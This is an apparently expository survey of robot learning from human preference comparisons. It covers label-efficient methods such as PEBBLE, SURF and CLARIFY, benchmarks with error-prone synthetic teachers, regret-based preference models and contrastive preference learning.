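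PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world collection. Lee and colleagues used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four tasks, such as opening a window. For opening a drawer and sweeping an object into place, the budgets were 25,000 and 50,000. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, 50,000 labels would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

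To measure the effect of each idea, Lee and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with 1,400 labels and added one idea at a time. Rescoring greatly improved the results, and exploration improved them further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on this robot and on the walker. Choosing queries by uncertainty beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but made no difference on the walker or the cheetah.

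The authors provided the human labels themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The 2017 backflip took 900 queries, but nobody measured whether the two flips were equally good.

PEBBLE also used 200 queries to correct the walker's gait. Trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the walker got top scores while using only one leg. With human labels, it learned to walk on both.

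### Training on the model's own predictions

PEBBLE stores far more behaviour than anyone labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label some of the rest. The program picks unlabelled pairs of segments, predicts which segment in each pair the teacher would prefer, and treats the prediction as a label if the model is at least 99% or 99.9% confident, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two segments' total rewards must then differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9, respectively.

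SURF also crops the clips, so that the model can learn something from its own predictions. The model predicts a preference between two 60-step segments, and SURF then cuts both to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, before training on them. The cuts can start at different points in the two segments. Training the model to give the same answer for the cropped clips discourages it from relying on details that depend on where a clip begins or ends. SURF crops the pairs with real labels too, assuming that the teacher's preference would stay the same. That assumption fails if, for example, a robot drops a plate in the last few steps and the crop removes them.

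With 400 synthetic labels, SURF succeeded at the window-opening task as often as a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE succeeded about half the time. SURF matched training on the true reward in four of the six manipulation tasks. On the walker task with 100 labels, cropping and self-labelling each helped, and using both worked best. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels.

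A confidence threshold of 95% gave worse results than a stricter one, probably because it let in more wrong labels. Even a strict threshold lets in wrong labels that the model predicts with high confidence, and training on them raises that confidence further. Park and colleagues tested only with a synthetic teacher that never made mistakes, so their results don't show what happens when the original labels are wrong.

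*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the internal representation of a large pretrained video model to infer preferences for unlabelled pairs from a handful of labelled ones. The reward model no longer has to generate its own labels, but it may inherit the video model's biases. The experiments included manipulation with a real robot.

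### Starting from earlier tasks

Both PEBBLE and SURF start every task with an untrained reward model. Hejna and Sadigh instead start with one that has learned from other tasks, since a robot that has learned to open drawers and windows already has experience relevant to doors. They use an existing technique, model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for starting weights w that minimise

Σ lossᵢ(w − α × gradient of lossᵢ at w),

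where i runs over the earlier tasks and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step on task i. The technique thus judges starting weights by how well the reward model performs after a little training. Opening and closing a drawer, for instance, call for nearly opposite rewards, so a single model that averages them would suit neither. But both depend on where the gripper and handle are, and good starting weights could make it easy to learn either reward from there.

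After each batch of answers on the new task, the program goes back to the starting weights and retrains on all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest weights gave worse results.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new Meta-world tasks, with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. On five of them, the policies did as well as those trained on the true reward. The method saves labels only on the new task. Pre-training used ten earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. A program generated these labels from known rewards, so no person had to provide them, but a robot maker would need suitable data from earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect the method to do worse than training from scratch if the new task is very different from the old ones.

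A person who knew the method and the tasks well then replaced the synthetic teacher. Closing a simulated window took 64 queries per policy, and closing a door took 100. With the same number of queries, PEBBLE never learned to close the window, though it made some progress on the door, which the arm could simply slam shut.

Choosing queries by disagreement often produced clips that looked identical to the person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the person skip queries, and chose half of them at random on these two tasks. Pre-training also made the queries easier to answer, because the arm was more likely to touch the object. Near the end of the window task, the person could compare a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's queries showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

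In the last test, a real Franka Panda arm carried out policies learned in simulation from synthetic labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 cm from its two reaching goals, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. The block ended up 18.8 and 5.6 cm from its two goals on average, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm for PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh had defined success as within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing, so the average result missed the threshold for all four goals.

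### Updating the reward model after every answer

Another way to save labels is to learn more from each answer. Zhou and Biyik's method, which tracks uncertainty along 200 main directions of a neural network's weights, does this with an extended Kalman filter, a tool that navigation systems use to update an estimated position from noisy measurements. Here the "position" is a point along the 200 directions, and each answer is a measurement:

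new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − predicted answer).

If the model gives A a 90% chance and the person chooses A, the error is 0.1. If the person chooses B, the error is −0.9, so the estimate moves nine times as far in the opposite direction. K determines how strongly the error changes each coordinate, and it is larger where the model is less certain. To track uncertainty about all the weights in a 5,000-weight network, the filter would need a table of 25 million entries, but it needs only 40,000 entries if it tracks 200 directions instead.

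The filter needs only the latest answer for each update, while the other methods in the comparison retrained on all the answers so far. Training with the filter took about 12 minutes on average, compared with 13 hours for the slowest alternative.

Its advantage came mainly from the way it learned from answers. Zhou and Biyik found that actively chosen queries gave slightly better predictions than random ones, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the methods predicted crowd-sourced human labels well, and actively choosing queries didn't help any of them with those labels. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from all five methods, the policies performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models were better than others.

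They also tested the method on recordings of real WidowX arms doing three manipulation tasks. Each query paired a successful attempt with a failed one, and a program, not a person, labelled the success as better. The filter was one of the two best methods at predicting these labels. But the reward model received only the gripper's position, rotation and opening from the recordings, so it had no direct information about the objects. They did not use the resulting reward to train an arm.

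### Why label counts mislead

These methods are measured by the number of labels they use, but some labels require much more watching than others. Lee and colleagues used 10-step segments on Meta-world, while later researchers used longer ones. The table therefore shows the number of labels multiplied by the combined length of the two segments in each pair.

| Task | Method | Labels | Steps per segment | Steps to watch |
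|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | PEBBLE | 2,500 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Opening a window | SURF | 400 | 60 | 48,000 |
| Sweeping an object into place | PEBBLE | 50,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Sweeping an object into place | Few-shot learning | 2,500 | 25 | 125,000 |

Park and colleagues report that PEBBLE needed about six times as many labels as SURF to open the window, but the two methods used almost the same amount of footage. SURF still has a real advantage, since it also beat PEBBLE when both had 400 labels and PEBBLE used 50-step segments. On the sweeping task, the reduction is eightfold in footage and twentyfold in labels. The time a person spends labeling would probably fall by a factor between eight and twenty, because even a very short clip takes a moment to understand.

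Estimates of labelling time can also be too optimistic. Park and colleagues write that 100 or 1,000 queries take only a few minutes. At three to five seconds each, 100 queries take five to eight minutes, but 1,000 take 50 to 83 minutes. Hejna and Sadigh's expert took about an hour to answer 400 queries, or about nine seconds per query, while training four door-closing policies in parallel. That time includes waiting for the policies to train, which the researchers couldn't separate from the time spent answering.

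Searching for a better query can also lengthen the wait, as it did with DemPref. But slower answers may be more useful. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each labelled 105 pairs of pick-and-place trajectories, using either a plain interface or one that helped them notice details and settle on criteria. The second group took longer per label but answered more consistently, and did not find the work more mentally demanding.

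*Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing queries by how much information they yield per second of a person's time. Suppose a comparison yields 0.5 bits in 4 seconds and a ranking of several clips yields 1.2 bits in 15. The ranking needs fewer queries, but the comparison provides information about 50% faster. In experiments with words and images, each extra item added more time when people ranked the whole set than when they only picked one. Response times for robot clips would need to be measured separately, since people have to watch the clips before answering.

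Collecting labels also takes up the robot's time. In Hejna and Sadigh's block-pushing experiment, the program made 20 queries every 5,000 steps, so collecting 2,000 labels took about 500,000 steps. A real arm making ten movements a second would need about 14 hours for that, plus the time to put the block back after each attempt. In the trials with people, the researchers also let the policies practise longer between rounds of queries, to make up for mistaken answers. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real arm, saving labels this way would require more hours of supervised practice.

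## B-Pref and learning from wrong or inconsistent answers

The fewer labels a robot learns from, the more harm each wrong one can do. Most of the evidence for PEBBLE and SURF came from a synthetic teacher that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a benchmark, or shared set of tests, whose synthetic teachers are programmed to make mistakes. The benchmark uses programs because testing every new method on people would take too long. A person's true reward function is also unknown, so nobody can measure exactly how well a robot satisfies it.

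### Five imperfect teachers

Each teacher compares segments using the task's hand-written reward but deviates from it in one way. The *stochastic* teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so it errs mostly on segments with similar rewards. The *mistaken* teacher gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries, however obvious the right one is.

Two teachers sometimes don't choose either segment. The *skipping* teacher discards a query if both segments earn less total reward than a threshold, and the *equal* teacher calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than that threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a segment. For example, if a robot averages 600 points per 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step segment, so the threshold is 3.

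The *myopic* teacher gives more weight to recent moments. Each step counts 10% less than the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight. If a robot spills some coffee early in a segment but later sets the cup down neatly, this teacher may overlook the spill.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method ten times with each teacher, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when every label was correct, even if the teacher skipped queries or called ties. They often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On the four-legged robot, teachers that skipped queries or called ties produced better results than the perfect teacher, possibly because a perfect teacher has to name a winner even when the difference is trivial, which trains the reward model to exaggerate that difference.

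*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for PEBBLE. The walking scores in the table are the average true reward per attempt, and the arm scores are success rates.

| Teacher | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
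| Mistaken, 10% | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistaken, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The hammering scores varied so much between runs that the differences among the first four teachers may be due to chance. The damage from a 30% error rate is much clearer, because PEBBLE failed at this rate even with at least twice as many labels as the researchers used at 10%.

Wrong answers harmed SURF more than PEBBLE, probably because SURF also trains on its own predictions, which can repeat earlier errors. Averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on all six of Cheng's tasks. On the walker, SURF scored 211 and PEBBLE scored 692.

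### Slips, look-alikes, ambiguity and disagreement

Real labels can be wrong for several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a person may press the wrong key by accident, regardless of what the clips show. B-Pref's mistaken teacher imitates such errors.

Clips can also be too similar to judge. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) give the example of two similar scenes in which the important object, a football, is barely visible. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues point out in *DAPPER* (2025) that clips that look different can be just as hard to rank if both are equally far from what the person wants. The stochastic and equal teachers imitate how people answer such close comparisons, but the equal teacher always recognises a tie, whereas a person may miss it and guess.

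Other questions are ambiguous. If one clip shows a robot reaching for a plate and the other shows it setting a plate down, the person has to decide whether to reward skill or progress. *STAIR* (2025) addresses such comparisons between different stages of a task. B-Pref has no ambiguous pairs of this kind, because a single reward always determines which segment is better. For the same reason, its teachers can't imitate people who disagree but each answer correctly by their own standard.

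Later experiments add some of this disagreement. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives synthetic users different rewards and applies all five of B-Pref's departures to every query. Kim and colleagues grouped synthetic users by taste and adapted the five departures to labels on single clips.

Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate slips from disagreement between people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark in which people choose suitable robot actions for a scene, measures label quality this way and treats differences between people as genuine. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of written answers, rather than robot clips, and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called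 it slightly better.

Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability p. The two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. One label in five would then be wrong, twice the rate of B-Pref's mistaken teacher. This estimate is rough because some people may have changed their minds, and robot clips may be easier or harder to judge than text.

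### Allowing for random answers

The standard repair is to assume that the person answers at random a fixed share of the time, ε. Christiano and colleagues set ε to 10%. Random answers favour each segment equally often, so the probability of choosing A becomes

P′(A over B) = (1 − ε) × P(A over B) + ε/2.

The training program then uses P′ instead of P in the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the reward model scores A 10 points higher than B, but the person chooses B. The plain model gives this answer a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰) = 0.000045, so the loss is −ln 0.000045 = 10. With ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.9 × 0.000045 + 0.05 = 0.05004, and the loss is 3.0. The loss from a single label can never exceed −ln 0.05, which also rounds to 3.0.

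The correction also changes how strongly a label influences the reward model. The slope of the loss measures this influence, as it shows how much the loss would fall if the model narrowed the gap slightly.

| Gap that the label contradicts | Loss, plain | Loss, corrected | Push, plain | Push, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

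Without the correction, one wrong answer can make the model underestimate how much better a clearly better behaviour is. Suppose a person compares 100 equally clear pairs of segments and makes one mistake. The plain loss is lowest when the model gives the better segment a 99% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6, even if the real gap is 10. The corrected model already allows for about five wrong answers in 100, so a single mistake doesn't limit the gap.

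The correction hinders learning when the model is confidently wrong. If the predicted gap of 10 is wrong, a correct label that contradicts it has just as little effect, and it would take about 1,200 such labels to match the effect of one label in the plain model. The formula also assumes that random answers are equally likely for every pair, which fits accidental errors better than errors on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

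Lee and colleagues tested a related method called label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. It gave only marginal gains with the mistaken teacher, and Cheng and colleagues found no consistent benefit at an error rate of 30%. But smoothing penalizes wrong labels differently from the random-answer correction. A label that contradicts a predicted reward gap of 10 still adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to the loss, so these results are weak evidence against the correction.

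Cheng and colleagues also tried mean absolute error, a loss that, like the corrected one, has an upper limit. At an error rate of 30%, it raised PEBBLE's success at pressing the button from 22% to 71%, but raised the walker's score only from 431 to 453. Limiting how much a wrong answer can add to the loss can therefore help a great deal, though not on every task.

### Filtering out implausible labels

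RIME, a method that Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, filters stored labels by their loss under the current reward model. It trains on labels with a low loss and ignores those above a threshold, unless the model gave the recorded answer a probability below 0.1%. In that case, RIME trains on the opposite answer.

The threshold follows from assuming an upper limit on the loss for correct labels. If that limit is 0.1, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. A wrong label then has a probability of at most 9.5% and a loss of at least 2.35, so any label with a smaller loss must be correct.

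In practice nobody knows the highest loss on correct labels, so RIME uses the highest loss among the labels it trained on in the previous round. It raises the threshold when losses vary widely, because correct labels can also look implausible when the robot starts to do something new. This increase shrinks as training goes on. RIME checks all the labels again at each update, so it can use a label that it ignored earlier.

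A filter like this needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so during PEBBLE's initial exploration, RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward. Once labelling begins, this also helps the policy keep what it learned while exploring.

Averaged over the five error rates, the robot pressed the button in 86% of attempts with RIME, compared with 50% with PEBBLE, and swept an object into a hole in 52%, compared with 19%. RIME doubled PEBBLE's score on the four-legged robot but made no difference on the cheetah. On the walker, at an error rate of 30%, most of the improvement depended on the early training. The full method scored 741, filtering and reversing labels without the early training scored 457, and PEBBLE scored 431.

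RIME also needs more labels as errors become more common. With 10,000 labels for the button task, its success rate was 100% when a tenth of the labels were wrong but 39% when three tenths were. Doubling the number of labels at the higher error rate raised the success rate to 80%.

RIME may discard correct labels because they contradict what its reward model has learned, even though this is also what makes them valuable. Suppose a robot has learned from early comparisons that laying the table faster is better. A person then prefers a slow clip because the fast one ends with a broken glass, which no earlier clip had shown. If the reward model gave that answer a 2% chance, the label's loss is 3.9, and RIME may filter it out. If the model gave it less than a 0.1% chance, RIME trains on the opposite answer, which makes the model's mistake worse.

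*TREND* (2025) splits this decision among three reward models. Each one learns from labels that another rates as plausible, so a model is less likely to reinforce its own errors. Li and colleagues report that TREND worked with error rates of up to 40%, but it used expert demonstrations as well as comparisons.

### Errors that a filter cannot see

The mistaken teacher errs equally often on every kind of pair, which makes its errors relatively easy to detect. Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that cluster on particular pairs, such as those with similar segments or the closest predicted totals. They used three simulated walking and running tasks, with error rates from 10 to 40% and five runs each.

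Errors lowered scores on the cheetah most when they fell on the pairs with the closest predicted totals. When 30% of the labels were wrong, RIME scored 182 with these errors, compared with 473 when the errors were spread evenly. At 40%, it scored 2, compared with 309. If the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, either answer adds 0.69 to the loss, so the loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one. Programs that choose queries by uncertainty ask about many such pairs.

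Wrong labels can do less harm when the segments being compared really are similar, because similar segments tend to have similar true rewards. On the walker, with 40% of the labels wrong, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on segments with similar recorded states and actions, and 120 when they were spread evenly. But this did not hold on the other two tasks. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much a robot will learn.

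Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which adds a bonus for exploring where its reward models disagree. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the conditions on the cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. If the winner were random, each of the four methods would miss first place 75% of the time. So RIME did better than chance on the walker and the four-legged robot, but its filter gave no reliable advantage. SURF was often the worst on the cheetah, and RUNE was the most stable.

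### Asking questions that people can answer

Another remedy is to avoid unclear questions, as Bıyık and colleagues did when they chose queries by information gain. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It uses both the answers people give and the pairs they skip to train a network that places segments on a map, with clearly different segments far apart and hard-to-separate ones close together. It then estimates which distances usually lead to clear answers and picks most of its new queries from pairs at those distances.

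Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with synthetic teachers that skipped pairs that were too alike. At the lower of two skipping levels, a simulated arm trained with CLARIFY opened a drawer in 84% of attempts, compared with 73% for the best competing method and 50% for an ordinary reward model. At the higher level, CLARIFY succeeded in 79% of attempts and the best competing method in 65%. The advantage was smaller or absent on some other tasks, such as inserting a peg.

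Kadokawa and colleagues change the robot's behaviour as well as the choice of queries. When a policy improves in small steps, its latest attempts look much like the earlier ones. Their method, DAPPER, therefore trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and asks people to compare attempts by different policies. A second network learns from past answers which pairs people can tell apart. DAPPER uses this network's predictions to choose queries and to reward the new policy for behaving in ways that people can distinguish from earlier policies. In tests on legged robots, DAPPER needed fewer queries than earlier methods and was the only method that kept learning as the comparisons became harder. Training every policy from scratch takes more computing, but the extra practice can take place in a simulator.

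Avoiding all difficult questions would be a mistake, though. Lee and colleagues found that, on the four-legged robot, the equal teacher called more ties when queries were chosen by uncertainty than when they were chosen at random, yet PEBBLE learned more. The ties did no harm because the teacher reported them correctly. If a person guessed instead of reporting a tie, the same queries would produce the kind of error that is hard for RIME to detect.

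### From synthetic errors to people

Researchers have not yet shown that robustness to synthetic errors carries over to labels from people. The most direct evidence is a small experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which five students with no background in robotics taught the simulated Hopper to do a backflip. The researchers told them only the goal. With 100 labels, RIME learned to do several flips in a row and clearly outscored PEBBLE.

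Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a hand-written backflip reward. Cheng and colleagues treat this as the students' error rate, but some of those labels may have been reasonable preferences, since OpenAI had found that a policy trained on its hand-written reward flipped less elegantly than one trained on human comparisons. The researchers also used the hand-written reward to score the two methods, so the result doesn't show which flip the students would have preferred. Cheng and colleagues think a method that works with several synthetic teachers is more likely to work with people, but they call for synthetic errors that are closer to human ones.

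Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found a similar gap even when the same person wrote the reward and answered the queries. This person labelled 1,000 pairs of clips of a simulated drone flying loops. Excluding ties, only 60.7% of the answers agreed with the written reward, whereas random answers would agree about half the time. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes, and the resulting policy flew continuous loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

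Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the written reward, which had no terms for timing or visual impression. But the reward also penalised jerky motor commands, which a viewer can't see directly, and the view of the drone affected how a loop looked. They did not report repeated answers to the same queries, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent answers.

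Their method, REC, allows for uncertainty in the reward model. It trains five networks and calculates

P(A over B) = Φ( (mean total of A − mean total of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and the spreads measure how much the networks disagree. If the means differ by 2 and both spreads are 1, A has a 92% chance. If both spreads are 3, the chance falls to 68%, so a surprising answer costs less. With labels from an error-free synthetic teacher, REC reached 88% of the score of a policy trained on the written reward, compared with 55% for an ordinary method, though results varied widely across the three runs. Merk and colleagues did not train the ordinary method on the human labels, so the real flights show that a robot can learn from such labels but not that REC made the difference.

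Some human labels contradict the written reward more often than random answers would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found contradiction rates of 60% and 55% in two sets of labels for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, and attributes them to exceptionally noisy labels. But random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time, so if these sets are large enough, people were probably judging by something the reward leaves out or scores differently. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of the five volunteers preferred the lower-scoring segment in some pairs because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen showed the scores. A robot that learned what these people wanted could therefore score lower on the written reward than one that ignored them.

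## The regret study and learning a policy without a reward model

Some answers that look like mistakes may be correct by a standard that the usual formula leaves out. When researchers apply the Bradley–Terry model to robots, they normally assume that people add up the reward within each clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall *regret*. If chance plays no part in what happens,

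regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the robot could still earn from a state by acting perfectly from then on.

Suppose two robots start four steps from a goal, and each step costs 1. One walks three steps towards the goal and the other three steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −3, so the usual assumption predicts a 50/50 choice. From the start, the best possible total is −4. The first robot ends one step from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −4 − (−3 − 7) = 6. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic formula gives the first robot a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

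The two assumptions can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is still speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, and another that escapes the wall with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would prefer the second.

The assumptions lead to the same ranking of complete attempts that begin in the same state, as long as outcomes don't depend on chance. The difference between them therefore became more important when researchers began using short clips instead of complete attempts.

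When outcomes involve chance, regret depends on the decision, not on the luck that follows. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor choice even if the ticket wins. Each action has an *advantage*, which is its expected total reward minus that of the best action in the same state. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. In the example of the robot, each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the step and the one needed to undo it each have a reward of −1. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

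### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers would reveal a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the person's own. The best segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are best in each state.

If people judge by partial return, even unlimited answers may not be enough to learn which action is best. This can happen when the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The person ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, and would give the same ranking if the prize were 9. But the gamble is worth taking for a prize of 11 and not for 9, so the ranking doesn't show which action is better. If the person judges by regret, their choice between the gamble and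 the safe action changes with the prize.

Partial return also leaves the reward's offset unknown, which matters when attempts can end at different times. If each segment is a single step, the answers contain no information about the *discount factor*, which sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones.

These proofs assume that people follow one of the two formulas exactly, so finding out which formula fits people better required an experiment.

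### Fifty people and a delivery van

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50.

After playing the game, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. For each pair, they could choose one of the routes, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

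The researchers had taught participants the reward, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every route. On answers kept out of the fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means partial return typically gave people's answers a probability of 54% and regret 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret fits better but still leaves much unexplained. Part of the remaining loss comes from the "same" answers, whose loss can't fall below 0.69 under either formula.

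A second test supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the route that had improved the van's prospects more.

With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret assumption also led to near-perfect driving more often than partial return did, but with 181 or more, both always did. The researchers had even collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return method, which did worse than random driving without those pairs.

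However, the game is much simpler than most robot tasks, and participants had learned exactly what each event was worth. The regret formula also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder when they don't know the task well.

### Why the usual assumption still works

Robots have learned a lot from methods that assume people judge by partial return, which is surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. These methods give each step a number so that the sums predict people's answers. If those answers follow regret, the numbers estimate advantages, not rewards.

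Maximising exact advantages still produces the best behaviour, because the best action in every state scores 0 and no action scores higher. It can also speed up learning, since each advantage already accounts for what the action leads to.

But small errors in the estimates can cause problems. If the estimates around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, the robot can keep increasing its total by circling forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will try to end the attempt even when it should continue. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each attempt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

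A simpler solution is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest estimated advantage. In only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds did this give a different result from treating the estimates as rewards. In 73 of those 75, two facts together predicted which approach would do better: whether the highest total estimated advantage around any loop was positive or negative, and whether the best behaviour ends the attempt.

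### Teaching people to follow the formula

Researchers can ask people to judge as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). The table shows whether each approach moved people's answers towards the intended formula, compared with a group that judged as usual.

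| Approach | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the calculated value beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The first approach is impractical because calculating the values requires knowing the reward that the robot is supposed to learn. The easiest approach is to change the question. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

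Training people to use regret may have failed in the second game because it tired them. They reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained to use partial return. The training also had less room to improve people's answers, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret fairly well.

Getting people to follow a formula doesn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, people trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what partial return can reveal. They suggest trying these approaches with robots, where people would have to judge without first being taught the reward.

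### From advantage to policy

Two methods from 2023 train a policy without a separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, kept the partial-return assumption. Their program learns a function Q, which estimates the total reward that follows an action. The reward for a single step is then

reward = Q(state, action) − γ V(next state),

where γ is the discount factor. The program can therefore calculate partial returns from Q and adjust Q to fit the comparisons. On eight simulated data sets with human labels, this did about as well as a separate reward model, or better, on six, and the results varied less between runs. But the policy and the implied reward change together during training, which sometimes makes learning unstable.

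Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, started from regret and removed Q and V as well. They used a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the robot for varying its actions. Its ideal policy π takes each action with probability

π(action | state) = exp(advantage / α),

where α sets the strength of the bonus for variety. Taking logarithms gives advantage = α ln π. The program can thus replace every advantage in the regret formula with the logarithm of a probability, which leaves the policy as the only unknown. For each segment, let S be the sum of α γᵗ ln π over its steps, where t is the number of the step. Then

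loss = −ln [ exp S(preferred) / (exp S(preferred) + exp S(rejected)) ].

Minimising this loss makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. The training resembles ordinary imitation learning, except that the policy also learns which actions to avoid.

The two robots from the earlier example show how the formula works when α = γ = 1. A policy that steps towards the goal 80% of the time and away 20% of the time has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 of choosing the first robot's three actions and 0.2³ = 0.008 of choosing the second's. The formula therefore gives the person's choice a probability of 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or 98%.

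But another policy might step towards the goal 8% of the time, away 2% of the time, and otherwise do something that nobody has compared. Its loss would be the same, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply S(rejected) by a number λ between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour. With λ = 0.5, the first policy's loss is 0.16 and the second's is 1.88.

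### Results on simulated robot arms

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six Meta-world tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labelled pairs of 64-step segments by their estimated regret, so the labels matched the method's assumption. The main competing method first learned a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning to the same recordings.

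With 10,000 comparisons and exact positions as input, contrastive preference learning did best on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two methods were about equal. Contrastive preference learning did better with images when the program compared every possible pair among 2,500 segments, winning on four tasks and tying on one. That is about 3.1 million comparisons, so a person would have to rank the segments instead of judging each pair. With images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other method, and its networks had 2.1 million weights, compared with 9.6 million.

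Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human labels for each of four data sets of simulated walking and hopping. On one data set their method did clearly better than the methods it was compared with, and on another it did clearly worse, perhaps because the person who labelled the data had followed rules fixed in advance. Because there were so few labels, they first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The policy therefore still depended on a learned model of preferences, although that model did not score individual steps.

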